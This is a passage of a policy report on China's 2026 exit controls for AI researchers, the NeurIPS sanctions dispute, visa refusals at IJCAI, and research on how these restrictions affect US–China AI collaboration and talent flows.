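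The wording supports the narrower reading. In Sinocism's translation, the clause applies to a citizen who violates these rules "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The Chinese original puts the violation and the danger in a single description of the same person, without the word for "or" that the drafters used elsewhere in Article 4. CISTEC's own Japanese translation also joins the two conditions. Officials explained the clause in the same way, according to a machine translation published by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026). Under this clause, officials therefore cannot bar an AI researcher from leaving just for having valuable knowledge or for working at DeepSeek.

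The technology clause is still broad. It covers violations of "other regulations" as well as export-control rules, and the danger only has to be possible. It does not require an earlier penalty or court ruling, so the department seeking a ban can apparently decide for itself that a violation took place. By contrast, Article 4's paragraph on fraudulently obtained travel documents applies only after the person has been penalized with administrative detention. The technology clause also sets no time limit, while the other bans in Article 4 last from six months to three years.

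China already had the broader power that some reporters attributed to the new regulation. Article 12(5) of the exit and entry law, in force since July 2013, lets central government departments bar any citizen who may endanger "national security and interests" from leaving (the Chinese text is in CECC's *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012)). Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor in Beijing, told Asia Times that the 2026 regulation names one situation that endangers those interests. The new technology clause does not cover a researcher who has broken no rule, but the older law requires no violation and could still be used to ban them from leaving. Article 65 of that law requires the department to lift a ban promptly once the grounds for it no longer exist.

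It is too early to judge how officials will use the new clause. By 6 November, Hamamoto had found no detailed implementing rules and no reported cases (*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, 2026).

### What it means for a scientific trip

Song and Guan list AI researchers among those who should take particular care. They advise companies to ask whether a conversation, remote access to a system or a file on a laptop could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. An engineer's explanation of an unpublished testing method at a foreign workshop could also count, depending on whether Chinese rules control that method. Song and Guan therefore advise key technical staff to check before they travel and keep a record.

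Under Article 3 of the regulation, anyone who writes an invitation letter for a traveller, including an event organiser, is responsible for its accuracy and must help officials verify it. Officials can ask the traveller for documents and electronic data, and can refuse permission to leave if the traveller gives false information. It is unclear how China would enforce the inviter's duty against a foreign university, but a vague or outdated agenda could cause trouble for the Chinese guest.

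### Published law and reported practice

| Control | Who it covers | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Security ban under the 2012 law | Any citizen who officials think may endanger national security and interests | Published law |
| Technology clause, September 2026 | Citizens who break export-control or similar rules and may endanger industrial or technological security | Published regulation |
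| Advice to avoid the United States, early 2025 | Leading AI executives and researchers | Wall Street Journal report |
| Surrender of passports, 2025 | DeepSeek staff | Press reports |
| Exit ban during the Meta investigation, March 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus | Financial Times report |
| Approval before travel, May 2026 | Selected AI staff at private firms | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Approval for relatives, September 2026 | Some spouses and children | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |

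The new regulation does not provide a legal basis for the approval requirement. Song and Guan conclude that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval, and the technology clause does not mention relatives. Officials may instead be relying on the 2012 law, on unpublished instructions or on pressure through employers.

The legal basis for a refusal affects what the traveller can do about it. A formal exit ban normally comes with written reasons and a route to redress, but if an agency never approves an AI engineer's trip, the engineer may have no formal decision to challenge. It is also unclear whether border officers would stop that engineer. Song and Guan explain that officers can enforce a restriction only when an authority has formally imposed it and notified them. But if the employer is holding the engineer's passport, the engineer probably can't travel anyway.

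### Beijing's reasons

Officials have defended the regulation by saying that some people illegally transfer technology after leaving the country. They have not explained the reported approval requirement, so the explanations for it come from press reports.

The main worry is that experts will reveal technical information abroad, deliberately or in conversation. A related worry is that foreign companies will hire them away. A columnist quoted by Asia Times said foreign companies had offered Chinese engineers higher pay, shares and US residence permits to help build copies of Chinese factories. The columnist was writing about batteries, solar cells and rare earths, but the Manus sale raised a similar fear in AI because an American company stood to gain a whole team.

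Officials also feared that the United States might detain an AI executive and use the case as leverage in negotiations. This fear has some basis in the visa fraud cases that American prosecutors brought against Chinese researchers and later dropped. However, it is a better reason to warn people about travel to the United States than to require approval for trips to any country.

Other governments also try to stop people from leaking technology. Hamamoto points out that American and Japanese export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with certain people inside the country as an export, but do not stop people who have the knowledge from leaving. China announced a similar rule on sharing in October 2025, then suspended it for a year. Such rules restrict what experts may share but still allow them to attend meetings.

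### The objections

Critics complain first that nobody outside government knows the standard for inclusion. 吳 reports the objection that officials have set no clear criteria and can therefore extend the controls as they like. People on the list have heard from officials, but their colleagues have to guess whether they will be next, and some may turn down foreign invitations to avoid attention. Foreign organisers have no public list to check before choosing speakers.

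The Next Web says that surrendering passports amounts to an exit ban without judicial review. It also argues that the policy complicates the international collaboration that has helped Chinese academic research. Both points are reasonable, but The Next Web names no project that the policy has damaged.

The controls could also defeat their own purpose. Bloomberg reported that they might make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and might push ambitious engineers to move abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important. China is also trying to recruit scientists from other countries, who may wonder whether they would be free to leave, though the published technology clause applies only to Chinese citizens.

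As with American visas, the security case for restricting travel is weaker for a short workshop than for a long stay or a job move, especially if the speakers have cleared their material in advance. Beijing's stated concerns are therefore a better reason to review what experts plan to share than to impose open-ended control over their travel.

### The refusal to meet advisers to the US Congress

Some meetings don't happen even when nobody in China has to travel. In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, sent a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first such visit in seven years. The delegates met Chinese officials, diplomats, think-tank experts and business representatives, but leading technology companies declined to see them, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights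 growing AI caution*. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the lack of meetings was "itself a data point".

The meetings would have taken place in China, so exit approval cannot explain this refusal. Analysts told Razdan that the refusal reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The companies also had their own reasons to be careful. The commission was gathering material for a report to Congress on China's military, economic and technological development, and its delegates arrived as the United States was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Public reporting does not establish whether officials told the companies to stay away.

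An AI safety body that invited the same companies might get a different answer, since it would not be collecting evidence for American lawmakers. But if a company declined, the travel restrictions on its staff might not have influenced its decision.

### Are safety researchers covered?

It is not publicly known whether the approval requirement covers AI safety researchers at universities and non-profit groups. Bloomberg's sources described people at private firms and did not mention safety research. The published technology clause neither singles out safety research nor exempts it.

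University researchers need their employer's permission for official trips, and the older controls on public officials already covered some prominent academics. Song and Guan explain that managers at publicly funded universities and research bodies can count as public officials, who may need approval for private trips too. A professor who also advises an AI company could be subject to both the university's rules and the newer controls on private firms.

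Staff at non-profit groups may not need a state employer's approval to travel, but officials reportedly choose whom to restrict based on importance, so working for a non-profit does not guarantee an exemption. Someone who writes about AI policy seems a less likely target than someone who has helped build an advanced model. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, has visited the United States, but one visit does not show how officials treat the field as a whole.

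Safety specialists at the leading companies are probably the most exposed to these controls. They may know how an unreleased model behaves and where its safeguards fail. Foreign testers would most like to discuss this information, and Chinese officials have the most reason to protect it. But none of the reports on the approval requirement names a safety researcher who missed a meeting because of it.

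## The 2026 NeurIPS dispute over sanctioned institutions

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the three leading conferences on machine learning. In March 2026 its organisers announced that they could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, and Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. The organisers withdrew most of the rule four days later. The rule was based on where authors worked, so it would have excluded a paper from a sanctioned company even if all its authors held valid visas.

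### Why safety researchers go

The NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit based in California, has held the conference since 1987. About 25,000 people attended in 2025, and the organisers accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among the authors, ahead of Google. The Wire China reported that China overtook the United States that year in the number of papers presented.

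Many AI safety researchers publish and meet at NeurIPS, although it is not an AI safety body. Much of the contact happens in workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject at the end of the conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops this year, including several on the safety and security of AI agents, model evaluation, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Chinese researchers can meet foreign colleagues at these sessions without either government arranging an exchange. An accepted paper also gives them an ordinary scientific reason to ask their employers for permission to travel.

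Companies use the conference to recruit. In 2025 ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou all had booths there, partly to attract Chinese graduates of American universities. Safety teams hire from the same pool of machine-learning researchers, so if a country's researchers stayed away, those teams would lose potential hires as well as the chance to talk with them.

### From the handbook to the apology

The organisers published their handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned blog analysis, reproduces the original clause on sanctions. According to the clause, US law prohibited the foundation from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", so the conference could not accept their papers. The clause linked to a US Treasury search tool for sanctioned names.

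On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a national society for computer scientists, urged Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended conferences and journals unless the organisers promptly corrected the rule, according to Guangming Daily (2026). The technology news site Leiphone reports in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* that Chinese universities use CCF's ratings in promotions and performance reviews. Removal could therefore have made a NeurIPS paper count for less in Chinese researchers' careers for years.

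The call for researchers to stop reviewing was probably the more immediate threat. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that the 2025 conference had more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. The organisers can make up for fewer submissions by accepting a larger share, but if reviewers leave, those who remain must read more papers or the reviews get worse. The organisers publish no breakdown of reviewers by country, so we cannot say how many might have left because of CCF's call.

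Some researchers were already refusing conference roles by then. Two at Tencent declined senior roles, according to a summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, announced that she would not review for the conference that year. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that other researchers wanted the foundation to move outside US jurisdiction.

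On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), China's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. Soon afterwards the organisers reversed the policy and apologised, according to Baptista's Reuters report. They blamed a miscommunication between the NeurIPS foundation and its lawyers. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page states, "The responsibility for that error is ours as an organization."

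The timing suggests that Chinese pressure sped up the correction, but we cannot tell how much. The organisers posted a vague first response on 26 March, before CAST acted, and researchers outside China were also objecting.

### What US law required

The organisers mistakenly treated several kinds of US restriction as if they had the same legal effect. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the SDN list, which names people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. The search tool in the handbook also covered other Treasury lists with much narrower effects. One names companies that the US government links to China's military industry. It bars Americans only from trading those companies' shares and other securities, and does not prevent them from reviewing a paper by a company's engineer.

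| US list | What it restricts | Chinese examples | Papers after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Nearly all dealings, including services | None named in the dispute | Refused |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Trade in the companies' securities | Huawei, SMIC | Considered |
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Exports to the organisation | Beihang University | Considered, unless also an SDN |

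The press named several Chinese firms that the wider wording would have covered. Caixin listed Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC, and The Wire China added CloudWalk. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) also mentioned the drone maker DJI and China Telecom among firms under US sanctions. None of these reports listed Alibaba or DeepSeek.

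Estimates of the total vary widely. The Wire China reported dozens of Chinese entities in the database, while Wang Feiyue (2026), in a Chinese opinion article, put the number barred at more than 800. Wang may have counted organisations on other US lists. The Star also named Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology as sanctioned. Beihang is on the Commerce Department's list, which is separate from the Treasury's, so the linked tool alone probably would not have flagged it. But the clause also mentioned "trade restrictions", so an author at Beihang could reasonably have thought it applied to them.

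Under the corrected clause in *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses papers from Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and from anyone the organisers "reasonably" believe represents or is affiliated with one. It will consider papers from institutions in the "Non-SDN" category. The new text wrongly places OFAC in the State Department. It also does not define "affiliated", so it is unclear whether a university scientist with a part-time post at an SDN could submit.

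Accounts also differ on how new the rule was. Caixin reported that NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions for the first time, but Baptista described an existing ban limited to the SDN list. The organisers say the corrected policy matches their past practice and that of the computing societies ACM and IEEE. Wang refers to allegations that the 2025 conference accepted papers by Russian scholars, then rejected them because of the scholars' institutions. If the allegations are true, the organisers were enforcing some version of the rule before they added it to the handbook.

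Even the narrower ban rests on an unsettled legal point. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service under these sanctions. Two earlier disputes ended in favour of publishing:

- In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. That allowed IEEE's journals to continue reviewing and copyediting papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba.
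- In 2019 IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then backed down after Chinese protests. The Commerce Department had clarified that its export controls did not cover peer review.

Neither decision settles what a conference may do for an SDN. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born researcher at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could have said in the handbook whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption. The criticism is fair, because an official answer would protect the conference better than their own reading of the law.

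The foundation must comply with US sanctions wherever it holds its meetings. When the dispute began, the press was already reporting that the 2026 conference would be in Sydney, but the location did not affect the clause. Holding a meeting outside the United States can remove the need for a US visa, but a different organisation would have to run the conference to avoid this kind of rule.

### What CAST kept in force

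The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) did not withdraw its measures after the apology. According to its *Statement* (2026), CAST will redirect the travel money to Chinese conferences or to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". Applicants for CAST-funded projects can no longer list papers from NeurIPS 2026 among their representative achievements.

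The second measure is narrower than some reports suggested. It covers only CAST's own projects and does not require universities to ignore the papers. CAST will still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society has evaluated it fairly. A Tsinghua professor could therefore publish at NeurIPS with little direct penalty, but a young researcher who depends on a CAST travel grant would lose that grant.

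CCF had demanded equal submission rights for all institutions. The corrected policy still excludes SDNs, so on a strict reading it does not meet that demand.

Formal penalties may matter less to researchers than how they expect colleagues and employers to view a submission. A Chinese scientist who had served as a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China in April that many peers had decided not to submit because they feared a paper would seem "politically incorrect" in China and hurt their careers. Another researcher was undecided and had co-authors in several countries and companies who faced different constraints. Meanwhile, national scientific bodies were asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

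These are anonymous accounts from before the May deadline, and no published figure shows how many Chinese authors or reviewers stayed away. In November the organising committee still included a tutorial chair from Peking University and an evaluations chair from Ant Group. Lijun Wu, one of its Chinese members, had stayed on, but wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others" and called for a more equal system of academic evaluation.

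The clause led to a call for a boycott within two days, when joint Chinese-American research was already declining. The organisers could correct their text in an afternoon, but the funding ban and individual authors' doubts lasted for weeks. An AI safety body that uses an American legal entity to pay experts or publish their work could make the same mistake. It would be wise for such a body to check which sanctions list applies to it before announcing whom it must exclude.

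### Three cities in December

NeurIPS 2026 has its main site in Sydney, from 6 to 12 December, and satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. The 2025 conference was also held in more than one country, with meetings in San Diego and Mexico City, according to Xiamen University's *NeurIPS 2025 showcases cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

The organisers' August registration guide discusses the size of the conference and the aim of "fair access to participants worldwide" (NeurIPS, 2026). Neither the guide nor the October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) mentions visas, so they don't support the idea that visa trouble led to the three-city format. The format lets authors avoid applying for a US visa by presenting in Sydney or Paris, but Chinese authors whose jobs are subject to travel controls need exit approval for any of the three cities.

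Each accepted paper came with one guaranteed registration, for an author the team had named as presenter. The presenter gave a preferred city, which did not affect whether the paper was accepted. If a city filled up, the organisers would allot the remaining places partly at random, taking "necessity and preference" into account. They did not allow changes of presenter or city once they had allotted places.

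The choice of city could decide whether some Chinese authors attended. The organisers sent out paper decisions on 24 September, just under eleven weeks before the Atlanta meeting opened. That is less than the twelve to fourteen weeks a Beijing Normal University professor needs to arrange an official trip to the United States, but it would be enough for Sydney or Paris if the visa took two to four weeks.

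An author who cannot travel does not automatically lose the publication. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires at least one author to register for in-person attendance, and a virtual pass is not enough. In "serious extenuating circumstances" the authors can send someone else to present. If nobody presents, the organisers may revoke the paper's acceptance. The handbook does not specify whether a visa refusal or a missing exit approval counts as an extenuating circumstance, and it is unclear how a late substitution fits with the ban on changing presenters.

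Separate sites may also reduce the chance meetings that many people attend for, which the format protects less well than publication. Sydney has 48 of the workshops, including *Agents in the Wild* and *Interpretability as a Science*, while a workshop on the security of language models is in Paris. A Chinese author who presents in Sydney will not run into an American colleague who chose Atlanta.

By 5 December, the day before the Sydney meeting opened, no public report had described a Chinese author missing NeurIPS 2026 for lack of a visa or exit approval. Such cases may still emerge, since authors often learn of a refusal late and have little reason to publicise it.

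### Visa refusals in Bremen

There is better evidence of visa trouble at another large AI conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. China had the most registered participants, with 669 (26 percent of the total), and Germany had 667. But Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants at the venue than that number implied. Bo An, a deputy chair of the programme committee, told the site that much of the gap arose because some visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou were very strict and refused many applicants.

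This is a second-hand account from a senior organiser, with no count of refusals and no named applicant. It is still direct evidence that problems getting German entry visas kept Chinese AI researchers from a scientific meeting. Leiphone did not report whether anyone also lacked exit approval, or whether the missing researchers worked on safety.

IJCAI is also a rough test of how much CCF's ratings matter. CCF had recently downgraded the conference from A to B, yet authors in China submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total. Leiphone concluded that people may overestimate how much the ratings influence where Chinese scholars submit. This may not hold for NeurIPS, because ignoring a boycott carries a political risk that submitting to a lower-rated conference does not.

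The 2027 conference will be in Kyoto. Bo An told Leiphone that the organisers were considering changes to the programme so that more Chinese participants could take part, but had not yet decided what the changes would be.

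## What the restrictions have done to US–China research in AI

Scientific papers list their authors' employers, so databases of papers can show how often American and Chinese scientists work together. Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in one such database, the Web of Science. According to The Wire China, Zhang found that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of jointly written papers has fallen in recent years.

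### Joint papers

The peak came too early for Proclamation 10043 to explain it, because most papers published in 2020 came from work that began before the order. But by 2019 the United States had shortened some Chinese students' visas and begun prosecuting scientists under the China Initiative, and the pandemic closed borders soon afterwards, so the trend line alone is not enough to separate these causes.

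The number of joint papers may have kept growing for longer than their share. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a Stanford count in which joint US–China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though growth in 2021 was 2.1 percent, the slowest of the period. The paper also links a fall in international collaboration on machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to less joint work between the two countries. It attributes this to political tension, but the evidence for that is mostly the timing.

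The share of Chinese papers written with Americans can also fall because Chinese scientists are publishing more overall. Suppose they publish 100 papers in one year, 25 of them with Americans, and 200 a few years later, 40 of them with Americans. Joint work has grown by 60 percent, but its share has dropped from 25 to 20 percent. Chinese output in computer science has grown quickly. Authors based in China accounted for 40 percent of the 40,000 articles that the computing society ACM published in 2025, double the 2020 figure, its director told The Wire China.

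*The Securitization of Science* (2026) supports this explanation. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in all 20 subject areas examined. The fall was smallest in engineering, at 2.7 percentage points, compared with 11.5 in neuroscience and 17.3 in psychology. If American security policy were the main cause, engineering should have had one of the largest falls. The paper concludes that the growth of Chinese science matters more than policies aimed at particular fields. However, its figures cover co-authors from every country, and the pandemic or a general fear of working with China could also have lowered the share in every subject.

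Zhang also sees research splitting into one cluster around China and another around the United States. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found something similar in nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The researchers compared the co-authorship network with randomly shuffled versions to find pairs of countries with stronger ties than chance would produce. In 2017–2021 the United States had such ties with 46 countries across several continents, and China had them with 17, mainly neighbours and allies. Most of the restrictions came too late to affect papers from those years much, so they probably did not cause the split, though they may have widened it.

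### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage. Kang reports in *Visa Restrictions and the Scrutiny of Chinese Scholars in the United States* that prosecutors investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged 24. At least 85 resigned, retired or were dismissed over allegations about their grants. Many cases concerned undisclosed foreign ties, not spying. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of hiding links to Chinese institutions, and dropped every charge a year later.

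Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied 6,926 STEM researchers in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013. They matched these researchers with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019. Afterwards, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the comparison group.

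Scientists with Chinese co-authors were also more likely to stop publishing. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still active, compared with 95 percent of the others, and the losses were concentrated in engineering, computing and the physical sciences. Many scientists switched topics, which on average reduced the loss of funding but did not protect scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware.

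The matching makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. But the pandemic began soon after the 2019 cut-off, and it may have hurt researchers with Chinese collaborators more, because China kept its borders closed until 2023. Li and colleagues attribute the whole difference to political tension, which probably overstates its effect.

The analysis of students in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers 2016 to 2019 to avoid the effects of the pandemic. It uses CVs that scientists posted on the website ORCID to compare people with ethnically Chinese names with everyone else. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who attended became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country after graduating. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking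 country, and better jobs in China cannot easily explain that change.

Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern among ethnically Chinese students who were not from China. No visa rule for Chinese citizens applied to them, so anti-Chinese feeling in the United States is a more likely cause. The effect also seems to have started before the China Initiative. The Initiative may have made it worse, but a study that begins in 2018 could miss part of the damage or attribute it to the wrong policy.

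The same researchers found that scientific output fell by 2 to 6 percent among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States, relative to matched colleagues. They found no significant fall among scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research. These results cover STEM as a whole, and scientists who post a public CV may differ from those who don't.

Evidence on departures is weaker. Kang cites a Stanford brief that found a 75 percent rise in departures of China-born scientists after the Initiative began. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tracked the employers listed in more than 2.3 million papers and found that moves from the United States back to China had steadily increased. But according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), the trend had been accelerating since the 2010s, so some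 of those who left after 2018 would have gone anyway.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin faculty at American universities and found widespread fear, which led some to consider leaving or to stop applying for federal grants. The survey does not show how many people acted on their fear. Another survey, from 2021, did include a comparison group. It found that 50.7 percent of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 11.7 percent of other scientists.

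Only one of these studies focuses on computer science. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that about half had started after 2018. The paper treats this as a sign that tensions drove out older professors. That conclusion is doubtful because a boom in computer science hiring would produce the same pattern. The number of these professors also kept growing, by an average of around 10 percent a year since 2000.

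### Where Chinese AI researchers study and work

The best data on AI researchers come from the NeurIPS conference. Analysts looked up where its authors work now and where they took their first degree, which is used as a rough guide to nationality. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 results, based on 675 authors. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) compares 2022 with a sample of more than 10,000 authors from 2025.

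| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Share of Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Sheehan and Zhuang report the same trend with slightly different figures for 2022, placing 42 percent of authors in the United States and 28 percent in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a separate count by The Economist, which also found that nearly 70 percent of Chinese graduates at the 2025 conference had stayed in China. About three-fifths had continued their studies there.

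More Chinese researchers are staying at home, but the group abroad has not shrunk relative to the field. Chinese graduates working outside China made up about 18 percent of all NeurIPS authors in 2019, 20 percent in 2022 and 18 percent in 2025 (the first row of the table multiplied by the share of Chinese graduates working outside China). Nearly all the growth in Chinese graduates' share of authors took place inside China. These figures do not rule out the possibility that the restrictions stopped the share working abroad from growing.

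Most Chinese-origin researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed long term, so 87 out of 100 is not clearly a change. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* reports that 83 percent of Chinese science and engineering doctoral graduates from 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023. Among earlier graduates, between 85 and 95 percent were still there after five years.

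American companies still depend on researchers born in China. Meta named 11 researchers when it set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, and seven of them were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had almost disappeared. Neither university is on CSET's list of 11, so refusals under Proclamation 10043 probably do not explain the drop. Some students may fear a refusal anyway, and others have good offers in China.

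### Two figures that need care

The net flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Net flow is the number of AI authors and inventors who move to the country minus the number who leave. Stanford HAI's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), instead describes a fall in "the number of AI scholars moving to the United States", and press reports often repeat this description.

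A net figure can fall sharply even if arrivals stay the same. If 1,000 people arrive each year but departures rise from 700 to 970, the net gain falls by 90 percent, from 300 to 30. The US net figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages, so 26.0 probably means about 26 people a month, or just over 300 in the year. The same dataset includes 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States.

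The figure also covers people of every nationality, and Zeki, the company that supplied the data, identifies talent outside China, so it is a poor guide to movement between China and the United States. The Next Web nevertheless cited the 89 percent figure as background to Beijing's passport policy in an article on China's travel controls. The figure is some evidence that the United States has become less attractive to AI researchers in general, or that more of them are leaving, but it does not measure how many Chinese researchers stopped coming.

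The other figure is a ratio of 30 to 1. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) says that this one researcher moved from the United States to China. Readers could easily take the ratio to mean that 30 Chinese researchers left for America that year for each one who went home.

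The Carnegie Endowment's 30-to-1 ratio compares two groups of NeurIPS authors by where they worked in 2025, regardless of when they moved. For every 30 with a first degree from China who work in the United States, there is one with a first degree from the United States who works in China. The ratio leaves out Chinese scientists who return home after an American doctorate. Yang Zhilin, for example, studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI. This method would class Yang as a Chinese-educated researcher working in China.

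The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how many Chinese researchers are going home. It was 46 to 1 in 2022, so the imbalance has shrunk, even though headlines cited the new figure as evidence of how strongly the United States still attracts talent.

### Can any study isolate the effect of visas?

Several things changed at about the same time as the visa rules. The pandemic stopped most travel between the two countries, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights was still less than 30 percent of what it had been before. American prosecutors and funding agencies investigated scientists with Chinese ties, and the US government restricted some joint research. Meanwhile, Chinese companies and universities began to offer work at the forefront of AI. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, described the shift as both a push and a pull and called China's AI industry "formidable", according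 to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

People who move often have several reasons, some of them private. The statistician Liu Jun, who left Harvard for Tsinghua, said the decision was for family reasons, according to a CNN report on scientists returning to China carried by Egypt Independent. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, lists shorter visas, more refusals and the $100,000 H-1B fee among the pressures pushing Chinese researchers out, along with the incentives drawing them home. The list is useful for deciding what to study, but it doesn't show how much each factor matters.

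None of the studies described above isolates visas. The two with the best comparison groups measure other things:

- Flynn and colleagues measured the effect of general hostility towards ethnically Chinese people, most of it before the proclamation existed.
- Li and colleagues studied established scientists who already worked in the United States and held grants, few of whom would have needed a new student visa.

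Zhang's analysis and the NeurIPS counts describe trends without a comparison group. The Carnegie Endowment gives two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay at home, visa restrictions and jobs in China's AI industry, but does not test how much each contributed. In the table, the share who stay rose most between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic, the prosecutions and Proclamation 10043 overlapped. CSET's estimate of blocked students does not measure the effect on research.

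A better test would compare graduates of Beihang University and the other institutions on CSET's list with graduates of similar Chinese universities that are not on it, before and after June 2020. Both groups lived through the same pandemic and could apply for many of the same jobs in China. If far fewer graduates of the listed institutions went on to American doctorates after the order, and the other group changed little, visas would be the most likely cause. The test would be imperfect because the official list is secret and some students in the comparison group may also expect refusals.

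It is also too early to measure the effects of the newest rules. Researchers who published at NeurIPS in 2025 mostly chose where to study years earlier, so IANS reports that recent visa limits may not show in the data yet. The same is true of China's exit controls, because reports that private AI staff needed approval to travel appeared only in May 2026, after all the datasets described here had ended.

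### What this means for AI safety papers

None of these studies counts AI safety papers separately, so they cannot show whether joint US–China work on safety has risen or fallen. The trends for AI as a whole are a reasonable guide to the supply of potential safety researchers, because safety groups hire from the same pool of machine-learning researchers.

Trends in US–China AI research as a whole are a poor guide to collaboration on AI safety. Safety is a small part of AI research, so one active partnership could noticeably change the number of joint papers. If a field produced 40 joint papers a year, a 10 percent fall would be four papers, which could be chance. Safety work may also respond differently to political pressure. Both governments may consider research on making models refuse dangerous requests harmless, but consider research on breaking those safeguards more sensitive than ordinary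 machine learning.

A useful count would need an agreed definition of a safety paper and a record of where each author worked at the time of the research. It would also need a comparison with British–Chinese or Singaporean–Chinese papers, to show whether any decline was specific to the United States.

### The knowledge that papers leave out

Researchers learn a great deal that they never publish, such as which experiments failed, how to rescue a training run or which test results to distrust. They usually learn this by working beside someone, so the restrictions might reduce this exchange even if the number of joint papers held steady. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, said of the new barriers, "What stops moving is the tacit layer" (*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a summary of a CNA report). Li expects leading researchers and founders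 to keep the contacts and money they need to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder.

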